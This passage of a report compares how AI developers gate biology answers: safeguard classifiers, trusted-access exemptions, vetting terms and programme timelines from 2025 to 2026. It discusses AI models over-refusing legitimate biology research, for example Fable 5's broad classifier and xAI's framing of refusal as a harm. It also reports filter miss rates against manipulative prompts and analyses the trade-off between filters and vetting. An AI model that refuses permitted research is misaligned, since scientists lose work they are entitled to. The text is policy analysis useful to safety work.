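The first two results come from cells in a dish and are still far from a treatment. The third is a rediscovery, and the system could draw on decades of published work on the subject. Together, the results suggest that the tool could be useful to biologists, which was the reason to want early access.

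Google offered that access through a Trusted Tester Program and invited research organisations anywhere in the world to apply. Organisations applied through an online form, according to R&D World, and successful applicants could use the tool through a web interface or an API. Google set no conditions about biosafety, security or the applicant's record in its announcement.

Google named four outside institutions that had worked on the experiments: Stanford University, Imperial College London with its Fleming Initiative, Houston Methodist Hospital and the company Sequome. They were research partners before the programme opened, so the list does not show who later joined as a tester.

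### Why early testing is not a safeguard exemption

Google did not offer members of its Trusted Tester Program answers that the system withheld from everyone else, so the program was not a trusted access program.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes the system's safeguards. Co-Scientist checks each research goal when a scientist enters it and rejects any that seem unsafe. It then reviews each hypothesis separately and withholds any it considers dangerous. The underlying Gemini models keep their ordinary safeguards, and the system logs all activity. Google tested the check on research goals with 1,200 deliberately harmful examples covering 40 topics.

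Gottweis and colleagues list the tester programme as one of the safeguards. Google was limiting a new tool to selected organisations while it learned how well the tool worked and how people might misuse it, rather than exempting those organisations from safeguards.

The hypothetical university virologists from the earlier sections might well have become testers. If they had asked the co-scientist why their virus was growing poorly, and the question had passed the safety check, they would have received a set of ideas to try. If the question had failed the check, their status as trusted testers would not have helped. They could have told Google that the check was too strict, since the programme was meant to gather feedback, but Google did not promise to change the result for them.

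### Who could use the co-scientist later

According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, Google DeepMind announced an "accelerated access program" in late 2025 for scientists at all 17 US Department of Energy national laboratories, beginning with the co-scientist. Google Cloud said the programme would expand to other tools in 2026. "Accelerated" refers to when the laboratories would get the tools, and neither announcement mentioned looser biology safeguards.

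In May 2026 Google began offering the system to individual researchers as an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that researchers from more than 100 institutions had helped develop and test it. The testers ranged from PhD students to Nobel laureates, according to CFOtech US. The drug company Daiichi Sankyo, the agricultural company Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories were trying a version for large organisations.

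A virologist without an institutional contract could ask for access to Google's Hypothesis Generation, which OpenAI's special access program did not allow. Researchers register their interest online and wait for an invitation. Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation* warns that registering does not guarantee a place.

Google DeepMind tightened its biology safeguards as access to the co-scientist widened. It commissioned independent tests of whether someone could misuse the system for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) purposes, then built custom classifiers to flag unethical research goals and reduce the risk of unsafe answers. It did not announce an exemption from these classifiers for its partners.

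### The biology safeguards on Gemini 2.5

Google's general-purpose models raised the same problem as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protection. A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it can help a "low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols significantly enough to substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google also sets a lower alert threshold for early warning.

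Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its main model in the first half of 2025, had not reached any of the critical levels. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August. The company said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level.

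Eight experts inside the company and seven outside it provided the main evidence by working through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much it would increase an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it was substantially more helpful than web searches in some parts of the process. Separate outside testers found that the model sometimes gave answers specific enough to act on, but also made mistakes only an expert would notice. OpenAI's testers had said something similar about ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier.

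Like the other two companies, Google added protections before it had settled the question:

- Changes to the model and the surrounding system stop it giving help that would materially assist an attack. Limits on how much each person can use the model make it slower to extract such help.
- An automated system reviews past conversations and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists.
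- Google can restrict or disable an account after human review finds serious misuse.
- Red-teamers keep testing whether these measures can be defeated.

Before the launch, an internal council reviewed Google's case that these protections were sufficient. Google argued in part that building a weapon would take many conversations over a long period, which would give the company more chances to notice. Anthropic had made a similar argument in May.

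Google DeepMind said it had designed the protections to have little effect on harmless answers, but it did not publish a false positive rate for biology. The closest figure comes from an automated test of whether a model follows instructions while remaining safe, on which Deep Think scored 9.9 per cent lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google attributed such losses to the model sometimes refusing harmless requests. The test covers all of Google's content rules, including those on hate speech and harassment, so it is weak evidence about virology.

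Google recommended Deep Think for "scientific and mathematical discovery", but in 2025 it described no way for vetted scientists to ask for fuller answers than its stricter biology safeguard allowed. Its human reviewers might recognise that a flagged conversation came from a vaccine laboratory. That could save the laboratory's account, but Google did not say that the laboratory would then get the answer.

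### Microsoft and the data held by IBBIS

Microsoft's best-known biosecurity work in 2025 concerned a different kind of safeguard, the software that DNA manufacturers use to check whether a customer has ordered the genetic code for something dangerous. In October, a team led by Microsoft scientists published a study in *Science* that tested whether this software would recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned.

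The team sent its designs to four developers of screening software, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. The developers then updated their programs, and each updated version missed only a few per cent of the cases. The sequences are described only as potentially dangerous because the team used a computer program to predict whether its designs were likely to work as proteins.

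The researchers then had to decide how much to publish. Other scientists would need the data to check the findings and improve screening, but the same data could help someone evade it. Some of the people they consulted wanted full transparency and others urged restraint, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

Access to the research is tiered, so more hazardous information is harder to obtain. Anyone can read the findings in the journal. The more sensitive data and methods, including the AI-generated sequences for possible toxins, are available only to researchers who apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation.

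IBBIS is therefore an intermediary between Microsoft and the applicants. OpenAI and Anthropic decided themselves which customers received exemptions, and they had commercial reasons to please large customers and to avoid a scandal. A non-profit that does not sell the product has less at stake in each decision. It may also know more about biosecurity than the sales or support staff who received applications at the AI companies.

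Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS among the contributors, alongside staff from the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Her involvement probably helps IBBIS judge which material is dangerous, but it also means that IBBIS controls access to research that one of its own staff helped produce.

The arrangement would be difficult to copy for an AI model. A researcher who receives files from IBBIS can keep them, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the decision to share them. A model's developer, by contrast, can watch how an approved customer uses it and withdraw the exemption if something goes wrong. That requires continuous monitoring of private conversations, which an outside body might not be able to do and drug companies might not allow. An outside body could more easily take over the first step, checking that a laboratory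 is genuine and works safely, and several developers could then rely on the same check.

The scheme would be useful to the hypothetical vaccine company if it wanted to study DNA screening, but not if it needed help with a failing virus culture, because IBBIS's approval does not affect what Microsoft's AI products will answer.

### What xAI filtered, and whom it might exempt

xAI came closest to the other two companies' exemptions on paper. In a February draft of its risk policy, xAI (2025) said that it would let Grok answer otherwise restricted requests from "some vetted, highly trusted users". Its only example of such a user was an outside safety auditor, who would need the answers to find out how dangerous the model was.

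xAI released Grok 4 in July without the safety report that other leading developers normally publish (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, reports that the version sold to businesses scored 60 per cent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test and the consumer version scored 71 per cent, compared with an average of about 22 per cent for human experts. In response, xAI put biology and chemistry filters on all its products, including its business API.

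xAI (2025) set out what the filters were for in a new version of its risk policy, published the same day. It had identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon with the help of specialists from SecureBio, RAND and other organisations. They were planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining the most dangerous materials, understanding how to alter a pathogen's traits, and laboratory methods. If a conversation matched one of these subjects, the filter would return a short message declining to answer.

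xAI called the subjects narrow, but the last of them covers a great deal of ordinary virology. It includes methods for growing pathogens that infect animals in cell cultures or eggs, as flu vaccine makers do. The hypothetical vaccine company's question about its failing culture would fall within it.

In the same document, xAI extended the clause about trusted users to "large enterprise customers under contract", so a big drug company could now qualify in principle. But xAI also changed its wording from "will" allow such answers to "may selectively" do so. It described no application process, gave no vetting criteria beyond knowing that the use was "benign or beneficial", and named no approved customers. The only beneficial use it described was still research into the risks of AI models.

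Read literally, xAI's clause also goes further than OpenAI's promise, which excluded weaponization. The exemption applies to requests that pose a real risk of contributing to mass violence or weapons of mass destruction, and xAI listed nothing that would always stay blocked. The company may have intended to set limits in each contract, but the policy does not state them.

In November xAI introduced a stronger filter with Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that, in tests, the filter missed 3 per cent of direct requests for restricted biology and 20 per cent of requests that included text designed to manipulate it. xAI's policy was to release a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. The 20 per cent figure does not necessarily mean that Grok 4.1 broke this rule, because Grok might refuse requests that the filter missed, and xAI did not say whether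 the rule covered requests with manipulative text.

xAI had also collected harmless biology questions for its internal tests, but the model card gives no figure for how many of them the filter blocked. As with Google, a researcher could not tell from the company's documents how often to expect a refusal.

At the end of December, xAI (2025) replaced the policy with one written to comply with a new California law on AI safety. The new policy kept the trusted-user clause word for word and still did not explain how to apply.

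xAI later put more emphasis on the harm of refusing too much. In *Biosecurity at the frontier* (September 2026), it described the risk of blocking routine biology as equal in seriousness to the risk of helping an attacker. It reported that its newer model, Grok 4.6, refused 59.2 per cent of the disguised dangerous tasks on BioSecBench-Refusal and completed 64.8 per cent of the routine ones. No other model in the test passed 50 per cent on both.

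xAI presented this as evidence that a model can examine the files and data supplied with a task and work out whether the task is safe. If that worked well enough, fewer researchers would need an exemption. But Grok 4.6 still failed to complete more than a third of the routine tasks. The approach also can't separate a vaccine maker from an impostor who submits the same files, which is the problem that vetting is meant to solve.

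### Meta, Amazon and Mistral

There is much less to report about the other large developers. Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. The twelve include Meta, Amazon and Microsoft but not the French developer Mistral.

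Anthropic had such a policy months before it turned on its classifiers, so having one does not show that a company filtered biology. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, named four companies that had said their best models might have dangerous biology capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A company that had not reached that conclusion had less reason to build strict filters or offer exemptions from them.

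**Meta**, the owner of Facebook, calls its policy the Frontier AI Framework. It has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. A laboratory that runs such a model on its own computers would not need an exemption from filters on Meta's servers, because its questions do not go through them. The model might still refuse a question because of its training.

**Amazon** has a Frontier Model Safety Framework for the models it develops, but Anthropic's rules on exemptions applied to biologists who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service.

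**Mistral** also releases the weights of many of its models, so the point about Meta applies to it too. It is not on METR's list, so researchers had no equivalent policy to check for a biology threshold or a clause about trusted users.

### The developers compared

"Not established" in this table means that the public evidence described above does not settle the matter either way.

| Developer | Stricter biology safeguard in 2025 | Safeguard exemption | Other form of access | Named partners |
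|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, from July | Announced, with applications through account representatives | Enterprise contracts and a custom research model | Thermo Fisher, Moderna and Retro Biosciences, but none for the exemption |
| Anthropic | Yes, from May | Yes, for vetted organisations | Claude for Life Sciences and free credits | Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and others, but none for the exemption |
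| Google | Yes, from August, on Deep Think | None published | Early testing of the AI co-scientist | Stanford, Imperial, Houston Methodist, Sequome and the US national laboratories |
| Microsoft | Not established for its AI models | Not established | Sensitive study data, through IBBIS | IBBIS |
| xAI | Yes, by August | Possible under its policy, but with no application route | None for biologists | None |
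| Meta | Not established | Not established | Downloadable models | None for biology access |
| Amazon | Not established | Not established | Other developers' models through its cloud service | None for biology access |
| Mistral | Not established | Not established | Downloadable models | None for biology access |

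## How much of the promised access was carried out?

By the end of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named an organisation that held a safeguard exemption. Anthropic had almost certainly granted some, while OpenAI may not have granted any. Both companies set up new programmes in 2026, and OpenAI named customers for its own in April. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology in its best public model in June, and did not take open applications for fuller access until the autumn.

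### The position at the end of 2025

A developer that promises special access has to take five steps before outsiders can judge whether it was worthwhile. It announces the access, opens it to applications, admits customers, names them and reports what they achieved. At the end of 2025 the two companies stood as follows:

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Yes, in June 2025 | Yes, in May 2025 |
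| Open to applications | Yes, through account representatives | Yes, through its support team |
| Customers admitted | Not established | Almost certainly, but the number is unknown |
| Customers named | None | None |
| Results reported | None | None |

The evidence that Anthropic admitted customers comes from its risk report of February 2026. The company narrowed its organisation-wide exemptions in November 2025, which it would have had little reason to do if nobody held one. It also reported a limit of 10,000 exemptions for one life-science company, but that figure doesn't show how many organisations Anthropic had admitted or how many people used their exemptions.

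The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Its help page for the Life Science Research Special Access Program described what its models may do "when we grant access", which could refer to approvals already made or to ones OpenAI still expected to make. In mid-2026, a year after the first promise, the page began with "We are building". The page was labelled as updated only 20 days earlier, which makes it less likely that OpenAI had forgotten to revise old wording. By then OpenAI was running a newer program for biologists, which may have replaced the 2025 program before it admitted anyone.

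Neither company published how many applications it received, how many it rejected or how long a decision usually took. A program with no named customers could therefore have had dozens of members or none.

Developers justified exemptions by the good that scientists would do with fuller answers, but by the end of 2025 there was no public example of a vaccine, diagnostic test or experiment that had depended on one. The successes that companies publicised that year, such as Novo Nordisk's faster clinical reports and Retro Biosciences' redesigned proteins, involved no disclosed exemption.

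### GPT-Rosalind and its named customers

OpenAI made more visible progress with a new model than with a less restricted version of an existing one. On 16 April 2026, almost ten months after its first promise, it launched GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology, for drug discovery and for turning laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the customers.

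At first OpenAI offered the model only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. According to Axios, Yunyun Wang, who leads the company's life-science products, told reporters that the program's limits were meant to get as much use as possible from the model while reducing the potential for misuse.

An applicant had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form, lists the other conditions in some detail. The organisation needed:

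- a clear process for reporting misconduct
- controls against misuse by its own staff
- a named person accountable for safety
- security systems that protect accounts from intruders
- rules that give access only to people with an approved need and remove it promptly when the need ends.

The person who submitted the form then had to show government identification and provide basic information about the business. OpenAI said the release was limited and that organisations it could not admit might be eligible later.

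These conditions were more useful to an applicant than the "governance and safety indicators" of 2025, because a laboratory could check whether it met most of them before applying. It could also find the application form without going through an account representative. OpenAI still did not say how long a decision would take.

OpenAI's tests give some idea what successful applicants gained. GPT-Rosalind scored higher than GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench. The biggest improvement was in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. OpenAI also worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, to test the model on unpublished RNA sequences, and compared its scores with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts at predicting what a sequence does,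 and around the 84th at generating new sequences. These rankings somewhat overstate how useful the model would be in practice, because a laboratory would not always know which of the ten attempts to trust.

Those results show how the model performed, not what customers achieved with it. In the launch announcement, OpenAI described the work with Amgen, Moderna and the others as under way and did not credit the model with a finished discovery at any of them.

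OpenAI also released a free plug-in that connects its models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Anyone could use it with the ordinary models, and approved customers could also use it with GPT-Rosalind. Like the connectors in Claude for Life Sciences, the plug-in came without an exemption.

Laboratories outside the United States waited longer. OpenAI opened a related biodefense scheme to qualified applicants worldwide around the start of June. On 11 September it ended the research preview and made GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organisations everywhere, still through the trusted access program, with published prices to follow on 5 October. Eligible laboratories in Europe or Asia could now apply for the main program, almost 15 months after OpenAI first promised one.

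### A model trained not to refuse

In 2025 OpenAI did not say how it would loosen both its models' training and its filters for approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026) answers this for the second model in the GPT-Rosalind series, a version of GPT-5.5 trained further on life-science data.

OpenAI changed two safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It trained the model "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", and it did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produced them. The primary safeguard is control over who can use the model.

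OpenAI still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable biological weaponization. A vaccine maker should therefore get a detailed answer about a failing virus culture, but not help turning a virus into a weapon. If the model wrongly gave that help, no filter would stop the answer from reaching the user.

OpenAI tries to make up for this with checks before it grants access and after the model answers. It first reviews the applicant's mission, proposed use, governance and ability to control who uses the model. It also verifies that businesses are genuine and screens them for compliance problems. Once the model is in use, OpenAI looks for signs of misuse with automated classifiers, account information and, where available, specialist review. It can then ask the customer for an explanation, or restrict or revoke access.

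Reviewers can also compare a request with the purpose that OpenAI approved. For example, a question about mutations that help a virus escape a vaccine would make sense from a company that updates vaccines, but would look odd from one that had applied to study plant enzymes.

The exchange of filters for vetting can improve safety if the vetting is good enough. Let *r* be the share of dangerous answers that a filter would catch, and *v* the share of would-be attackers who get through the vetting. If everything else is equal, removing the filter and adding the vetting leaves the risk unchanged when:

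*v* = 1 − *r*

OpenAI's reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 in the company's difficult 2025 test. At that recall, the break-even value of *v* is 0.162, so the vetting would have to keep out about five of every six attackers. That standard is easy to meet for a process that checks identity, business records and research purpose.

An attacker who got through the vetting would receive detailed dual-use answers that the public model is trained to withhold. The attackers most able to deceive a vetting team may also be the most dangerous, and someone who steals a genuine customer's login avoids the vetting altogether. OpenAI did not report a test of its vetting in the system card, so the value of *v* is unknown.

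OpenAI treated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High capability in biology, the same level as GPT-5.5 and one level below Critical. On Labwork Bench, a private test about how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the outcome, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent for GPT-5.5.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biological risk test except the one on troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI explained that it had not specifically trained the model on virology. The hypothetical vaccine company from the earlier sections would gain permission to ask its question, but the new model might know slightly less about growing viruses than the one that had not fully answered it. An exemption from the restrictions on OpenAI's ordinary models might serve the company better.

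### A separate tier for the ordinary models

OpenAI did create such an option. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use OpenAI's mainline models for biology, and directs those that need its most capable biology model to GPT-Rosalind. In 2025 OpenAI promised fuller answers from models that the public already used, and this option is closer to that promise than GPT-Rosalind is.

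The permitted uses include developing vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, public-health work, computational biology, laboratory support and supervised teaching. Investors can also use the tier to assess life-science companies. Each customer may pursue only the activities in its approved application, so a company that OpenAI approves for data analysis cannot assume that virus work is covered.

OpenAI attaches legal promises, or warranties, to the application. Among other things, the customer warrants that it has:

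- policies on misconduct and channels for reporting it, such as an anonymous or whistleblower system
- basic controls on insider risk, such as regular reviews of who has access, separation of sensitive duties and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who is responsible for insider threats and oversees use of the program.

The customer must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms. Because the rule covers suspected incidents, a laboratory that notices an odd login on a Friday evening cannot wait until its security staff return on Monday.

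The customer also guarantees that its answers on the form are entirely true and promises to report material changes. A false or outdated answer counts as a material breach of both the biology terms and the customer's main agreement with OpenAI, so a company that forgot to report a change in its research could put its whole ChatGPT contract at risk.

The customer must cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the customer's approved credentials in breach of the terms and a third party sues. OpenAI exempts only government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause, which might include some state universities. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund, and it can change the terms by posting a new version online.

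These conditions give a customer strong reasons to supervise its scientists and protect their accounts, and they shift much of the risk from OpenAI to the customer. A large drug company has lawyers and security staff who can assess such promises, while a small laboratory would have to persuade its university to make them.

The tier is easier to enter than the 2025 scheme in one respect. An organisation without an OpenAI account can submit the form, and one without a signed contract comes under the standard services agreement. But the applicant must prove an affiliation with an organisation and have authority to apply on its behalf, so an individual scientist still can't apply alone.

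### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI also set up Rosalind Biodefense, a scheme for people building defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. The company pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch their projects, which can include forecasting epidemics, detecting them early and screening DNA orders. Separately, selected US and allied government bodies with approved missions in public health or biodefense can use GPT-Rosalind.

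OpenAI named several partners, most of which described plans:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, was looking forward to testing the model.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how AI could help scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add GPT-Rosalind to a system for screening altered enzymes.
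- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations was to receive access for its effort to develop vaccines within 100 days of a new threat.

OpenAI carried out part of its June 2025 aim of working more closely with governments through the government route. As with the commercial customers, the names of the government participants were public before any results.

### Anthropic's block on biology in Fable 5

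Anthropic, by contrast, reduced access for most scientists. It had kept its system of exemptions into 2026. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the safety document for *Mythos Preview*, that restricted model, introduced in April, still had controls for customers exempt from the classifiers. But the comparably powerful model that Anthropic released to the public in June blocked almost every question about biology.

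Anthropic released the model in two forms. Anthropic (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed. HLTH (2026) reported on 11 June that only selected biology researchers and participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity partnership, could use Mythos 5.

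When the classifiers blocked a question to Fable 5, the system automatically sent it to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. In 2025, API customers had to write their own software to do this. Biologists whose questions were blocked now got an answer, but not from the model they had chosen.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company released the model with a very broad classifier. Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift, whereas in May 2025 the company had only been unable to rule this out for Opus 4. Building a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic chose the broad one so that people in other fields could use the model immediately, and accepted that it would frustrate legitimate biologists. Scientists did complain, and on 7 August Anthropic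 announced a revision.

Anthropic revised the classifier by rewriting its constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining it. The original classifier had left a wide safety margin by blocking requests that were almost certainly harmless. Narrowing this margin let users ask about symptoms, laboratory results and textbook biology with far fewer interruptions.

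In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. This overall reduction is a poor measure of how much the change helped researchers. If Fable 5 produced 100 such fallbacks before the update, it would produce about 15 afterwards for the same traffic. If ten of the original 100 came from professional researchers, all ten could be among the remaining 15, and those researchers would have noticed no improvement.

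Anthropic confirmed that this group had gained little. It wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development" because the classifiers still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the 85 per cent figure specifically to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Questions about life-science research and development still went to the company's Opus models.

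Most of the remaining blocks were therefore deliberate. A more accurate classifier would not have helped a virologist whose work Anthropic had chosen to restrict. The company said the solution for professionals was trusted access.

Researchers lost a lot from the restriction because the model was good at the blocked work. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, the next version, software for designing proteins and sent its designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound successfully, compared with a typical success rate of 10 to 15 per cent. Designing such molecules is an early step in making many drugs. The results were published before most outside scientists could use these abilities.

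### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic presented the answer in stages. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged that its most capable model blocked life-science research and called an access program for scientists one of the company's highest priorities. The program took shape over the following months:

- **27 August 2026.** Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a program it was developing with the US government. Other biology and chemistry researchers remained limited to Opus models.
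- **1 September 2026.** It released Mythos 5.1 and called the scheme the Life Sciences Verification Program. Only US organisations could use the model. The program was by invitation, according to IntuitionLabs.
- **By November 2026.** Life-science researchers could apply for access to advanced capabilities through the program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the latest version of the model.

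Government decisions probably caused some of the delay. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the government approved. In September the company said it was working with the government to extend Mythos 5.1 to more partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. Anthropic did not explain how much say the government had in choosing individual scientists.

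Biologists also had to wait longer than security specialists to apply. On 1 September, Anthropic had not yet opened enrolment in its biology program, but security teams could already apply to the equivalent program for cybersecurity, although it did not yet include the Mythos models.

Anthropic's life-science program began with Mythos and later expanded to less powerful models. In *Introducing the Life Sciences Verification Program*, Anthropic offers professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Safeguards in other fields, such as cybersecurity, stay in place.

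For designing new protein binders, fuller access to Opus 5.5 may be almost as useful to a laboratory as access to Mythos. On Anthropic's 24-hour test of this work, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent without safeguards. Ordinary customers can use Opus 5.5 too, but not in the unrestricted form that Anthropic tested.

Participants also have to accept some loss of privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. It was developing a system to run these checks on data in the customer's own storage. Until that was ready, eligible cybersecurity customers with existing zero-retention agreements could keep them for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not mention the same exception for life-science customers, although a drug company's questions might contain equally valuable secrets.

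The number of participants is unknown, as it was for the 2025 exemptions. Anthropic referred to its "first participants" without naming or counting them, so OpenAI remained the only one of the two companies to identify organisations in its program.

### The 2025 and 2026 terms compared

The table sets the terms for each company's 2025 scheme beside those of its later programs.

| Term | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
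|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | ChatGPT agent, then GPT-5 thinking models, then its services in general | GPT-Rosalind, or ordinary models through the research tier | Models with the biology classifiers, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| Route | Account representative | Online forms | Support team | Invitation, then application |
| Location | No published limit | For GPT-Rosalind, the US first and worldwide from 11 September | No published limit | US organisations in September, with wider access planned |
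| Main conditions | Biosafety, security and intended use | Public benefit, governance, insider controls and security | Legitimacy, security, compliance history and business need | Professional life-science work and vetting |
| What approval changes | More detailed dual-use answers | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 does not refuse sophisticated biology | Fewer or no classifier blocks | Safeguards designed for professional research |
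| What remains | Blocks on weaponization and "other acute risks" | For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, trained refusals and later review | Trained refusals and monitoring | Safeguards in other fields, and 30-day data storage by default for Mythos |
| Named customers | None | Four at launch, then biodefense partners | None | None known |

OpenAI kept its central promise, though late and in a different form, by giving vetted institutions a model that would discuss advanced biology in detail. There is no public evidence that any of them got the less restricted version of ChatGPT agent that OpenAI had described in July 2025. OpenAI's first announcement had also described "maximally helpful" models, but GPT-Rosalind still refuses weaponization requests.

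OpenAI also changed how it enforces those limits. In 2025 it promised to keep blocking answers about weaponization, even for approved customers. With GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it relies on the model to refuse and on reviewers to notice when the model answers anyway. Approved scientists face fewer mistaken blocks as a result, but OpenAI would learn of some dangerous answers only after the user had read them.

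OpenAI's conditions also shifted from laboratory safety towards organisational controls. In 2025, OpenAI listed biosafety controls among its few criteria. Its published conditions for GPT-Rosalind emphasise misconduct reporting, insider risk and account security, and do not mention biosafety by name. This brings OpenAI closer to Anthropic, whose 2025 criteria did not mention biosafety either.

Anthropic carried out its 2025 promise sooner than OpenAI. It almost certainly had exempt customers within months of activating the classifiers, while OpenAI's scheme was still only a plan. But when Anthropic released Fable 5, part of its next generation of models, most professional biologists could no longer use its best public model for their work, and the company had no open program ready to restore their access. Anthropic did not say in its announcements whether organisations with older exemptions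 received any priority.

By late 2026 both companies offered a restricted model to vetted life scientists and a way to get fuller biology answers from more widely available models. The hypothetical vaccine company would have had a good case for all of these, because its purpose, security department and legal status are easy to check.

The university virologists with personal subscriptions would still have found it harder to get access. OpenAI required someone with authority to apply for the university. Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 as a model for vetted individuals as well as organisations. On its page for Mythos 5.2, it invited life-science researchers to apply but said it currently gave access to a set of vetted organisations, so it is unclear whether it would approve a scientist who applied alone. The group's leader could have replaced the laboratory's scattered personal accounts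 with a single account through Anthropic's new plan for scientists, which offered 10,000 free or discounted places for a year to verified academic and non-profit groups. The virologists would still have needed separate approval to ask Claude's best models about their virus.

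## How did biosecurity experts, safety analysts and scientists respond?

Most outside commentary in 2025 was about whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon and whether the new safeguards would prevent it. Few commentators discussed the exemptions for researchers. Public complaints about access began in 2026, when Anthropic blocked nearly all biology in Fable 5 and scientists who used ChatGPT through personal accounts found they could not apply for fuller answers.

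### What the press reported

News reports focused on the danger. In TIME, Perrigo began with the possibility that the newest AI models could help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic, then described the classifiers and Anthropic's payments to people who report jailbreaks. Perrigo referred to legitimate users as customers Anthropic did not want to lose, but did not mention that they might apply for an exemption.

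Fortune covered ChatGPT agent in a similar way two months later. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, noted that the same abilities could lead to medical breakthroughs and listed OpenAI's safeguards, but left out the trusted access program. Semafor's short news item *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) also left it out. It quoted the publication Transformer as saying that humanity was relying on the "good graces" of AI companies.

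News stories for general readers left out the exemptions, which made sense because the developers had given them only a few sentences. But a biologist who followed the subject in the news would not have learned that researchers could apply for one.

When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, Axios reported the main conditions for access. It also noted that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval. The benefits that OpenAI hoped approved laboratories would produce were therefore still mostly in the future.

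### What biosecurity institutes asked for

Nikki Teran, a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for acting before it had definitive evidence of risk and for publishing a detailed account of its tests. Teran also confirmed that OpenAI's biodefense summit had taken place in July, with government researchers and non-governmental organisations.

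Teran left open how OpenAI would balance research needs against security in its trusted access program, and what vetting would let in qualified researchers while keeping the system secure. OpenAI's help page gave only an outline of the vetting.

With Teran's assistance, NTI published a much fuller answer of its own in January 2026, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework draws on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It covers tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins, rather than general chatbots. But developers of both have to decide whom to trust, and NTI's proposal is more specific than anything OpenAI or Anthropic published in 2025.

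Carter and Butchello sort tools into four levels of risk and recommend different checks for each:
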